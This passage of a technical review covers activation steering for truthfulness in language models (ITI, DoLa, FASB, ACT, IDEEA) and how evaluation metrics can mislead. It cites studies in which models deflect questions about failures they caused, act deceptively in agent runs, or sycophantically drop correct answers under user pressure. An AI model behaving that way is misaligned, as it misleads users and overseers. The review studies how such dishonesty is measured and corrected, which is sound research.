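$$\max\{0,\ P(T)+P(I)-1\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{P(T),\ P(I)\}$$

The lower limit applies when every uninformative answer is true, which is a reasonable approximation for replies such as "I have no comment". Here are ITI's results on that assumption, with each score given without and then with ITI:

| Model | True (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) | Both (%) |
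| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B, standard prompt | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 28.1 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt | 49.5 → 53.5 | 100 → 96 | 49.5 → 51.4 | 49.5 → 49.6 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.1 → 64.3 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 48.2 → 72.1 |

Alpaca's gain is almost entirely in useful answers. Vicuna also gains useful answers, by 16.5 points even under the least favourable combination of limits. With the few-shot prompt, however, LLaMA-7B's entire gain may be in empty answers.

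It is therefore important to check which version a paper reports. Lin and colleagues report the share of answers that are both true and informative. Li and colleagues report the product of the two separate shares. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), which tests compressed models, also reports the product. Comparing one kind of figure with the other could create a false difference, which for GPT-3 would be 16 points.

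### When silence is the better answer

Sometimes an evasive answer is the right one. TruthfulQA's usual prompt, for example, includes a question about the square root of a banana, with the answer "I have no comment." ITI made one answer worse by making it less evasive. LLaMA-7B had no comment when asked which company makes the objectively best razor, but with ITI it named Gillette.

*Listen to the Layers* (2026) counts these replies separately, which makes the trade-off visible. It compares DoLa with other decoding methods that leave a model's activations alone. Here are DoLa's results on Qwen-2.5-14B:

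| Answer | Without DoLa (%) | With DoLa (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, other than "I have no comment" | 46.5 | 28.3 |
| "I have no comment" | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| False | 31.0 | 17.3 |

DoLa raised the truth score by almost 14 points, from 69.0% to 82.8%, while the model gave far fewer true answers with any content. Whether that is harmful depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a true answer is worth 1, a reply of "I have no comment" is worth 0 and a false answer is worth $-c$. DoLa loses 18.25 points of true answers and avoids 13.75 points of false ones, so it is worth using only if

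$$c > \frac{18.25}{13.75} \approx 1.3$$

A medical chatbot would probably pass that test, and a trivia game would not.

The combined score reflected the problem in this case, falling from 42.7% to 27.5%. It did not reflect it for another decoding method, DeCoRe, on Llama-3-8B, where it rose from 37.8% to 48.6% even though the share of "I have no comment" replies rose from 13.5% to 33.8%. Among the other answers, the share that were true fell from 61% to 55%. The informative score rose to 71%, which is only possible if the language model that graded the answers counted many of the "I have no comment" replies as informative.

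Accuracy on the non-evasive answers alone is not comparable between the two methods, because the model evades different questions under each. It is better to sort every answer as true, evasive or false and count how many move from each group to each of the others between methods. These counts separate evasive replies that replace falsehoods, which are improvements, from those that replace useful true answers, which are losses.

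### Side effects on other behaviour

Truth scores also don't measure how ITI affects text that has no question in it. Li and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary web text with ITI switched on. Vicuna had the best truth score but also the largest decline in prediction. Its average loss per token rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so its perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between) doubled from about 14 to 29. Alpaca's perplexity rose by about 43%.

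The broadest evidence on side effects comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built steering vectors for 67 behaviours, such as humour, empathy and asking for clarification, and tested them on two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their own target, depending on the model. For each of these:

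1. They generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, four times each, and kept the strengths low enough for the text to stay fluent.
2. A language model judge scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
3. They fitted a line to each behaviour's scores as the strength increased. The side effect is the change along that line over the full range of strengths.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest effects exceeded one point. In a small control experiment, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at a much higher strength. So most of these effects come from the vectors themselves, not from disturbing the model in general.

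A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation. Many vectors make answers either more elaborate, with more examples and unrequested suggestions, or more terse. An honesty vector could easily do the same, and a judge who likes detailed answers might mistake added detail for greater honesty.

Honesty itself is not one of the 67 behaviours. The closest are disclosing uncertainty, correcting misconceptions, keeping claims within the evidence and resisting false premises in a question. Steering worked for all four on the smaller Gemma model. Ong and colleagues report that steering towards disclosing uncertainty made answers less thorough, but steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty.

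Such mismatches are common. Where two behaviours each had a significant effect on the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. The similarity between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of side effects, partly because it is the same whichever vector is applied. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector with little similarity to the refusal direction did not reliably leave refusals intact.

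Each side effect is an average over 96 prompts, from coding problems to messages from angry customers. A vector could make a model more thorough with programmers and less thorough with customers, and the two changes could cancel out in the table. The data are too noisy to show whether this happens. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half, the differences between prompt types in one half only weakly matched those in the other (a correlation of 0.28).

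### Honesty vectors and refusals

The side effect with the highest stakes is a change in how often the model refuses dangerous requests, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested adding hallucination and sycophancy vectors during fine-tuning to stop a model from picking up those traits. On all three models, the hallucination vector made harmful requests much less likely to succeed, but the models still hallucinated at least 70% of the time. The vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucination, possibly in part because the fine-tuning data had weakened refusals and the vector undid some of that damage.

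A seemingly beneficial side effect may also have little to do with honesty. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reduced sycophancy in three Qwen3.5 models by adding a vector during training. Refusals did not consistently improve, and they declined in the 2-billion-parameter model. Where they did improve, vectors in random directions sometimes improved them as much or more.

An intervention can improve one kind of honesty without improving another. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Gemma-3 along a truth direction made its answers more accurate both before and after a user disagreed, but the model remained about as likely to abandon a right answer under pressure. Someone who measured only accuracy after the disagreement would wrongly conclude that the model had become harder to sway. Steering along a separate sycophancy direction did make it harder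 to sway, with little effect on accuracy.

### What to report beside the average

*SteeringSafety* (2025) provides a good model for reporting side effects. For every steering method, it gives the improvement in the target behaviour and, separately, the unintended change in every other safety-related behaviour it tests. Reports on honesty interventions could do the same, and add the flips that show who gains and who loses. This is how the results of the agent study would look:

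| Figure | Li, Guo and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Average effect, with a 95% interval | +21.6 ± 4.1 points |
| Flips in each direction | 121 to honest, 13 to deceptive |
| Honest runs lost | 5.2% of all honest runs, 27% of those steered |
| Invalid outputs | 1.4% of all runs |
| Flips between two unsteered runs | Not reported |
| Flips under a random push of the same size | Not reported |
| Side effects on other behaviour | Not reported |

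Automatic graders may score invalid outputs as if they were real answers. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, many of the strongly steered examples repeated a word or short string dozens of times. Scoring was based on comparing each text with the correct and incorrect reference answers, so these outputs still received scores, but the scores meant very little.

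A question-answering test should also report the share of evasive replies and the share of answers that are both true and informative, counted answer by answer. All of these figures are most useful when broken down by the groups the researcher named in advance. The second unsteered run and the random push each require one more pass through the test, and side effects need their own tests. The rest only requires counting answers the researcher already has.

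## Can the intervention be adapted so that it helps without harming?

Adaptive interventions can adjust to the input by steering only some answers, pushing harder on some than on others, choosing between several directions, or changing fewer parts of the model. Most get better average scores than a fixed vector, but there is little evidence that they make fewer answers worse. One selective rule damaged a model's general knowledge more than a fixed vector did.

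### When steering is worth it

Suppose the unsteered answer is wrong with probability $q$. Steering repairs a wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$. It raises the chance of a right answer only if

$$q\,r > (1-q)\,s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{s}{r+s}$$

In the earlier flip table for LLaMA-7B, ITI corrected 243 of 559 false answers (43%) and made 56 of 258 true answers false (22%). At those rates, steering is worthwhile only when the answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If making a true answer false is worse than leaving a false one uncorrected, the threshold is higher.

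LLaMA-7B was wrong so often that steering every answer still gained 22.9 points. A perfect switch, which steered only the false answers, would have gained 29.7. If a better model were wrong only 10% of the time, and steering corrected false answers and made true ones false at the same rates as before, steering everything would lose 15 points, while the perfect switch would gain 4. Deciding when to steer therefore matters more for models that are usually right.

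Real switches make mistakes in both directions. In the agent experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, steering spoiled 13 honest runs that the detector had wrongly flagged. The detector also missed 34 deceptive runs. Steering repaired 56% of the deceptive runs that were flagged, so it would probably have repaired about 19 of the missed ones. Failing to steer therefore did more damage than steering wrongly in that test, but only because half of the runs were deceptive.

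### Going back when an answer goes astray

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, let the model start its answer normally and steer only if the answer seems to be going wrong. Their method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), works as follows:

1. Train a probe on every attention head, as in ITI, and keep the 24 most accurate heads. The probe's weights also serve as the steering direction θ.
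2. Let the model write. From the tenth token onwards, average the probes' estimates that the answer is untruthful.
3. If this average, $p$, exceeds a threshold β of 0.4 to 0.5, delete the last ten tokens.
4. Rewrite them and finish the answer while adding $\alpha\,p\,\theta$ to each chosen head.

The backtracking is there because a model that has already written half of a false sentence will probably finish it. These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA:

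| Method | True (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 |
| ITI | 94.5 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| SADI | 77.7 | 98.5 | 76.6 |
| FASB | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 |

SADI, a method from 2024, rescales selected activations instead of adding a constant, so the size of the change depends on the input. Its combined score matches ITI's, but it produces many more false answers and far fewer empty ones.

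Without backtracking, FASB's score dropped to 62.1%. It was 72.6% when Cheng and colleagues used only the question to decide whether to steer. Waiting for the complete answer and then rewriting it from the beginning gave 82.0%, slightly better than the standard version, but took about twice as much computation for each rewritten answer. The question alone therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether an answer will need steering, although the question-only version was at a disadvantage because the probes were trained on questions with answers attached.

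The benefit of adjusting the strength is less clear. Using the same strength for every flagged answer scored 82.1% on written answers, higher than the full method, but only 43.0% on ranking prewritten answers, compared with 48.7% for the full method.

It is also unclear how selective FASB is. With β set to zero, the method steers at the first check whatever the probes show, and it still scored 78.2%. The score was 74.0% at β = 0.2 and 78.2% at β = 0.3, so the best threshold's 2.4-point advantage could easily be noise. At β = 0.4, the detector flagged 407 answers. If that count covers half of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which would fit the two-fold test, FASB steered almost every answer. In that case, much of its gain may come from how it steers rather than from leaving good answers alone.

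Another problem is that the published baseline may come from a different set-up. At β = 0.9 hardly any answer should trigger steering, so the results should match those of the unsteered model. The truth score nearly does, at 65.0%, but only 84.4% of the answers are informative, compared with 99.5% for the unsteered model in the table. Measured against the β = 0.9 result, FASB would have gained 26 points instead of 14, with no loss of informative answers, and the version without backtracking would have scored above the baseline instead of below it.

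### Moving only the tokens that look dishonest

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* makes the decision separately for every token. Both of its selective rules start from a classifier trained to separate honest from dishonest answers. Let $\hat v$ be the honesty direction at length one, $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$ the position of a token's activation $h$ along it, and $m$ the classifier's boundary. If $\rho \ge m$, neither rule changes the token. If $\rho < m$, the first rule moves it to a fixed target $t$:

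$$h \leftarrow h + (t-\rho)\,\hat v, \qquad t = \mu^{+} + \alpha\,\sigma^{+}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\sigma^{+}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest training examples along the direction. The second rule reflects the token across the boundary:

$$h \leftarrow h + 2\alpha\,(m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

Under the mirror rule with α = 1, a token lands as far above the boundary as it was below it. The researchers used α = 4 on Llama-3.3-70B, which puts the token seven times as far above the boundary as it was below it. If the boundary is at 0, a token at −1 moves to +7 and one at −0.1 moves to only +0.7. The target rule, with its α of 36, would move both to the same point, 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest example. Wrongly flagging a borderline token therefore does much less harm under the mirror rule than under the target rule.

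The results show this cost. In 112 test scenarios, the prompt told the model about a failure it had caused and instructed it to deflect questions about it. A language model judge scored the replies for honesty from 0 to 100. The last column gives Llama's accuracy on MMLU, where there was no dishonesty to correct:

| Rule | Honesty, Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty, Qwen3.6-27B | MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
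| No steering | 24 | 31 | 82.2 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 80 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 66 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | 62 | 54 | 78.9 |

The target rule lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, more than the fixed vector did. The researchers traced this to Llama's activations on neutral text, which often fell below the honesty boundary, so the rule treated ordinary exam questions as dishonest. This makes sense because the classifier was trained only to separate honest from dishonest answers, and an algebra problem is neither. The target rule did not have this problem on Qwen.

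The mirror rule did the least damage but was also the least effective on both models. On Qwen, the fixed vector restored more honesty than either selective rule. The selective rules had a clearer advantage in long conversations, where models steered with the fixed vector repeated themselves most. They also add almost no computation, since checking a token takes one extra vector multiplication at one layer.

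### Adjusting the strength

A method can also steer every answer but push harder when the activations look less truthful. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, combined this with the use of several directions. Their method, ACT, works as follows:

1. For each training question, subtract the average activation of its false answers from that of its true answers.
2. Sort these differences into clusters, usually three.
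3. Train separate probes for each cluster and choose the 24 best heads for each.
4. While the model writes, push each chosen head along every cluster's direction, with a strength that depends on that cluster's probe.

For the output $z$ of one head, the rule is

$$z \leftarrow z + \sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha\,\big(1-\hat p_c(z)+\beta\big)\,v_c$$

where $\hat p_c(z)$ is the probe's estimate that the activation is truthful and β is a small constant, zero in the main experiments. An estimate of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the full push, and an estimate of 0.1 leaves nine tenths.

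The paper tests the two ideas separately on LLaMA-7B. Its truth scores are lower than those in the ITI paper because OpenAI had withdrawn the original grading models.

| Directions | Strength | True (%) | True × informative (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 24.0 | 23.1 |
| One | Fixed | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| One | Adaptive | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Several | Fixed | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| Several | Adaptive | 58.0 | 42.3 |

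Adapting the strength of the intervention adds only about 2 points to the combined score, whereas using several directions adds almost 13. ITI, which uses a fixed strength, scored 29.9% with its usual direction, the difference between the two means. This matched the score of adaptive strength with a worse direction.

Some of ACT's gain is also less useful than it looks. The share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truth score, fell from 96% to 73%. For a question describing the financier Bernie Madoff, ACT changed Llama 2 7B Chat's answer from "Bernie Sanders" to "I have no comment". This counts as a repair, although the model still did not give the right name. Human experts found that true answers rose from 23.4% to 47.9%, a smaller gain than the automatic grader's 24.0% to 58.0%.

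The problem was worse in one of the larger models. With examples in the prompt, ACT raised LLaMA-65B's truth score from 58.1% to 72.3% but lowered the share of informative answers from 84% to 70%. If every uninformative answer counted as true, the share of answers that were both true and informative stayed at 42%.

LITO, another method from 2024, produces answers at several increasing intervention strengths, then selects one or declines to answer if none seems reliable enough. This avoids having to find one strength that suits every question, but the model has to write several answers to each.

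### Choosing a direction for each input

ACT pushes along all of its directions at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, choose one direction to suit the current activation. Their argument is that true answers come in several kinds, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single average direction may push every answer towards the same kind. IDEEA builds on ITI:

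1. For each selected head, sort the activations of true answers into $n$ clusters and those of false answers into another $n$, where $n$ is between 2 and 6.
2. Pair every false cluster with a different true cluster. The vector from the centre of the false cluster to the centre of the true one is a candidate direction.
3. Of the $n!$ possible pairings, keep the one whose vectors are most alike, because they should all represent the same concept.
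4. At each token, choose one of the $n$ vectors and add it in the same way as ITI.

With six clusters there are 720 pairings, few enough to try them all. The selected pairing maximises the total cosine similarity between its vectors:

$$V^{*} = \arg\max_{V}\ \sum_{i<j}\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

Step 4 has two versions. "Nearest-cluster" finds the cluster centre closest to the current activation and uses the vector attached to it. "Min-perp" picks the vector with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, so that the push changes the activation's direction as little as possible.

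The six test models were all instruction-tuned, and the prompt included six sample questions with answers. The table also has SEA, a fixed method that projects activations onto chosen subspaces instead of adding a vector:

| Model | No steering | ITI | SEA | IDEEA (min-perp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | .567 | .509 | .873 | .785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .706 | .752 | .835 | .792 |
| Mistral 7B | .777 | .810 | .785 | .798 |
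| Llama 3 8B | .689 | .681 | .727 | .815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .585 | .770 | .749 | .749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | .279 | .463 | .271 | .572 |

The paper calls this score truth × information, but the reported numbers match the share of individual answers that are both true and informative.

Min-perp improved all six models, by an average of 34%, compared with 16% for ITI and 17% for SEA. The nearest-cluster version gained 28.5%. The smallest model strongly affects these averages because min-perp doubled its low starting score. Without that model, min-perp's average gain would be 20%. SEA did best on Llama 2 and Qwen, and ITI was slightly ahead of min-perp on Mistral and Gemma 2 9B, so choosing a direction for each input is not always best.

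IDEEA's advantage over ITI comes mainly from giving more informative answers, not more truthful ones. Averaged over the six models, both methods raised the truth score by 3.3 points, but IDEEA raised the share of informative answers by 11.7 points and ITI by only 3.1. On Llama 2, IDEEA's truth score was slightly lower than the unsteered model's (92.9% against 93.7%). The whole improvement there came from giving fewer empty answers, which helps users but does not correct false beliefs.

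The paper's own figures show that refusals on Llama 2 fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of all answers under ITI, although the paper attributes ITI's poor result there to a rise in refusals. Uninformative answers as a whole rose from 37.0% to 45.1%, because those that weren't refusals went from 0.5% to 14.5%. The pattern is stronger on Llama 3, where refusals fell from 18.7% to 0.3% while uninformative answers rose from 20.8% to 27.6%. A check for stock refusals would miss this increase in other uninformative answers.

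IDEEA's results are also hard to compare with FASB's. Both papers applied ITI to the chat version of Llama 2 7B and used the same two grading models, yet ITI gained almost 10 points in one and lost 6 in the other. The unsteered model was already 93.7% truthful in the IDEEA tests but only 66.8% truthful in the FASB tests, so the prompt probably explains much of the difference. An adaptive method's advantage over ITI therefore depends partly on how well ITI suits the set-up.

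Making IDEEA more flexible did not improve it. When the researchers dropped the fixed pairing and matched each input separately to its nearest true and false clusters, the score was lower than nearest-cluster's on all six models, by 3.3 points on average. Letting the number of clusters vary between heads lowered the score by another 4 points. With only a few hundred training questions, some of the clusters probably reflect noise, and a more flexible rule can fit more of that noise.

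### Steering fewer numbers

Instead of changing the direction, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, change how much of the model the intervention touches. They worked with single dimensions, meaning individual numbers within an activation vector. In Llama 2 7B Chat, they took one attention head with 128 dimensions and steered some of them one at a time on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

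| Intervention | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.5 |
| ITI on the whole head | 71.6 |
| SADI on the whole head | 73.7 |
| Dimension 84 alone | 74.5 |

Other dimensions made no difference or lowered accuracy. Steering four helpful dimensions together did better still, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain. A vector for the whole head can therefore contain helpful and harmful parts that partly cancel out. The best single dimension's score is probably inflated, though, because it was the highest of about 32 that they tried.

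Their full method, AUSteer, selects dimensions without testing each one. It compares right and wrong answers to the same questions and counts how often a dimension's value is higher for the right answer. Let $f_i^{+}$ be that share and $f_i^{-}$ the share of pairs in which it is lower. The method keeps at most 100 dimensions in the whole model, those with the most consistent differences, and rescales them:

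$$x_i \leftarrow (1+\gamma_i)\,x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases}\alpha f_i^{+} & \text{if } f_i^{+}>f_i^{-}\\ -\alpha f_i^{-} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The push is proportional to the current value $x_i$, so a dimension that is inactive for a given input stays inactive. Across five reasoning and mathematics tests, the better version of AUSteer averaged 61.3% on Llama 2, compared with 59.0% for ITI and 56.0% with no steering. It also beat ITI on Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Feng and colleagues did not test truthfulness or honesty.

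Changing fewer numbers does not guarantee that the intervention harms fewer answers. In their example for dimension 84, the right answer is yes, and steering makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. More BoolQ questions have the answer yes than no. If the dimension just favours "yes", steering it would raise overall accuracy while making the model worse on every kind of question where the answer is no. The Yes-or-No bias that Tan and colleagues found poses the same risk.

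### Can anyone predict whether steering will work?

Some warning signs are visible before anyone steers a model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for them in 36 datasets of assistant behaviour, using contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat. One useful sign is how well the training examples agree. Each pair of examples gives a difference $d_i$, and the steering vector $v$ is their average, so agreement can be measured as

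$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(d_i, v)$$

Behaviours with higher agreement were easier to steer reliably. A simple case shows why. If all the differences have the same length and the average cosine similarity between two of them is $c$, then their agreement with $v$ is about $\sqrt{c}$ when there are many pairs. When $c = 0.64$, the agreement is about 0.8 and the vector represents a typical pair well. When $c = 0.01$, the agreement is about 0.1, so the vector is nearly at right angles to a typical pair and pushing along it could easily have the wrong effect on some inputs.

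Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the vector separated positive from negative examples well. This seems to conflict with Ying and colleagues' finding that their best general detector steered badly, but Braun compared different behaviours using the same kind of vector, while Ying and colleagues compared different vectors on the same questions. Good separation can therefore be a sign that a behaviour is steerable even if it is not a good way to choose a vector.

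These measures require almost no extra computation, since they only use activations the researcher already has. But they apply to a whole dataset, so they do not identify which of its inputs are anti-steerable. The early-token classifier in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* comes closer to doing this, because it classifies each answer separately. Its moderate success suggests that a system could stop a failing intervention early and go back, much as FASB does with a failing answer.

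FASB's probes, however, estimate whether an answer is untruthful ($q$), not whether steering would repair it ($r$) or spoil it ($s$). A switch based only on $q$ would steer even when the model lacks the fact it needs. A better switch would be trained on questions that the model had answered both with and without steering, so that it could predict the effect of steering.

### Fewer harmed answers or just a better average?

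None of the papers that introduce these adaptive methods seems to report how many right answers became wrong. The limits on the fraction harmed still show what their averages allow. In this table, harm means that a true answer became false or, on MMLU, that a right answer became wrong:

| Test | Method | Right before → after (%) | Harmed (% of all questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B Chat (FASB tests) | ITI | 66.8 → 94.5 | 0 to 5.5 |
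| | FASB | 66.8 → 93.9 | 0 to 6.1 |
| TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B | ITI | 24.0 → 38.1 | 0 to 24.0 |
| | ACT | 24.0 → 58.0 | 0 to 24.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B Chat (IDEEA tests) | ITI | 93.7 → 95.7 | 0 to 4.3 |
| | IDEEA | 93.7 → 92.9 | 0.8 to 7.1 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B | Fixed vector | 82.2 → about 69 | 13 to 31 |
| | Target rule | 82.2 → 65.8 | 16.4 to 34.2 |
| | Mirror rule | 82.2 → 78.9 | 3.3 to 21.1 |

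The ranges for fixed and adaptive methods overlap in every test, so the averages alone do not prove that any adaptive method harmed fewer answers. They come closest to proving it for the mirror rule, which would have to spoil many answers and repair almost as many to match the fixed vector's harm. Cheng and colleagues plausibly suggest that ITI may spoil correct answers and that FASB avoids this by not intervening in them, but ITI left so few false answers in their test that it could not have spoiled many.

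There is slightly more evidence on differences between groups. The adaptive methods of Cheng and colleagues and of Wang, Chen and colleagues both raised TruthfulQA scores in most categories. But the category charts compare each method with no steering, so they don't show whether it narrowed the gaps between categories that a fixed vector leaves. FASB's gains on other multiple-choice tests were very uneven, with 33 points on a story-completion test and 2 on MMLU.

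IDEEA made none of the six models worse, whereas ITI made two worse. But IDEEA's gains varied as much from model to model as ITI's did, with a standard deviation of about 10 points for each. ACT's gains were similarly uneven across prompts. With the standard prompt, ACT added 16 points to LLaMA-7B's combined score and ITI added 6. When the prompt also contained truthful examples, ACT added 7 points and ITI added none. The adaptive method, ACT, still helped where the fixed method, ITI, no longer did, but its gains differed between the two prompts at least as much as ITI's.
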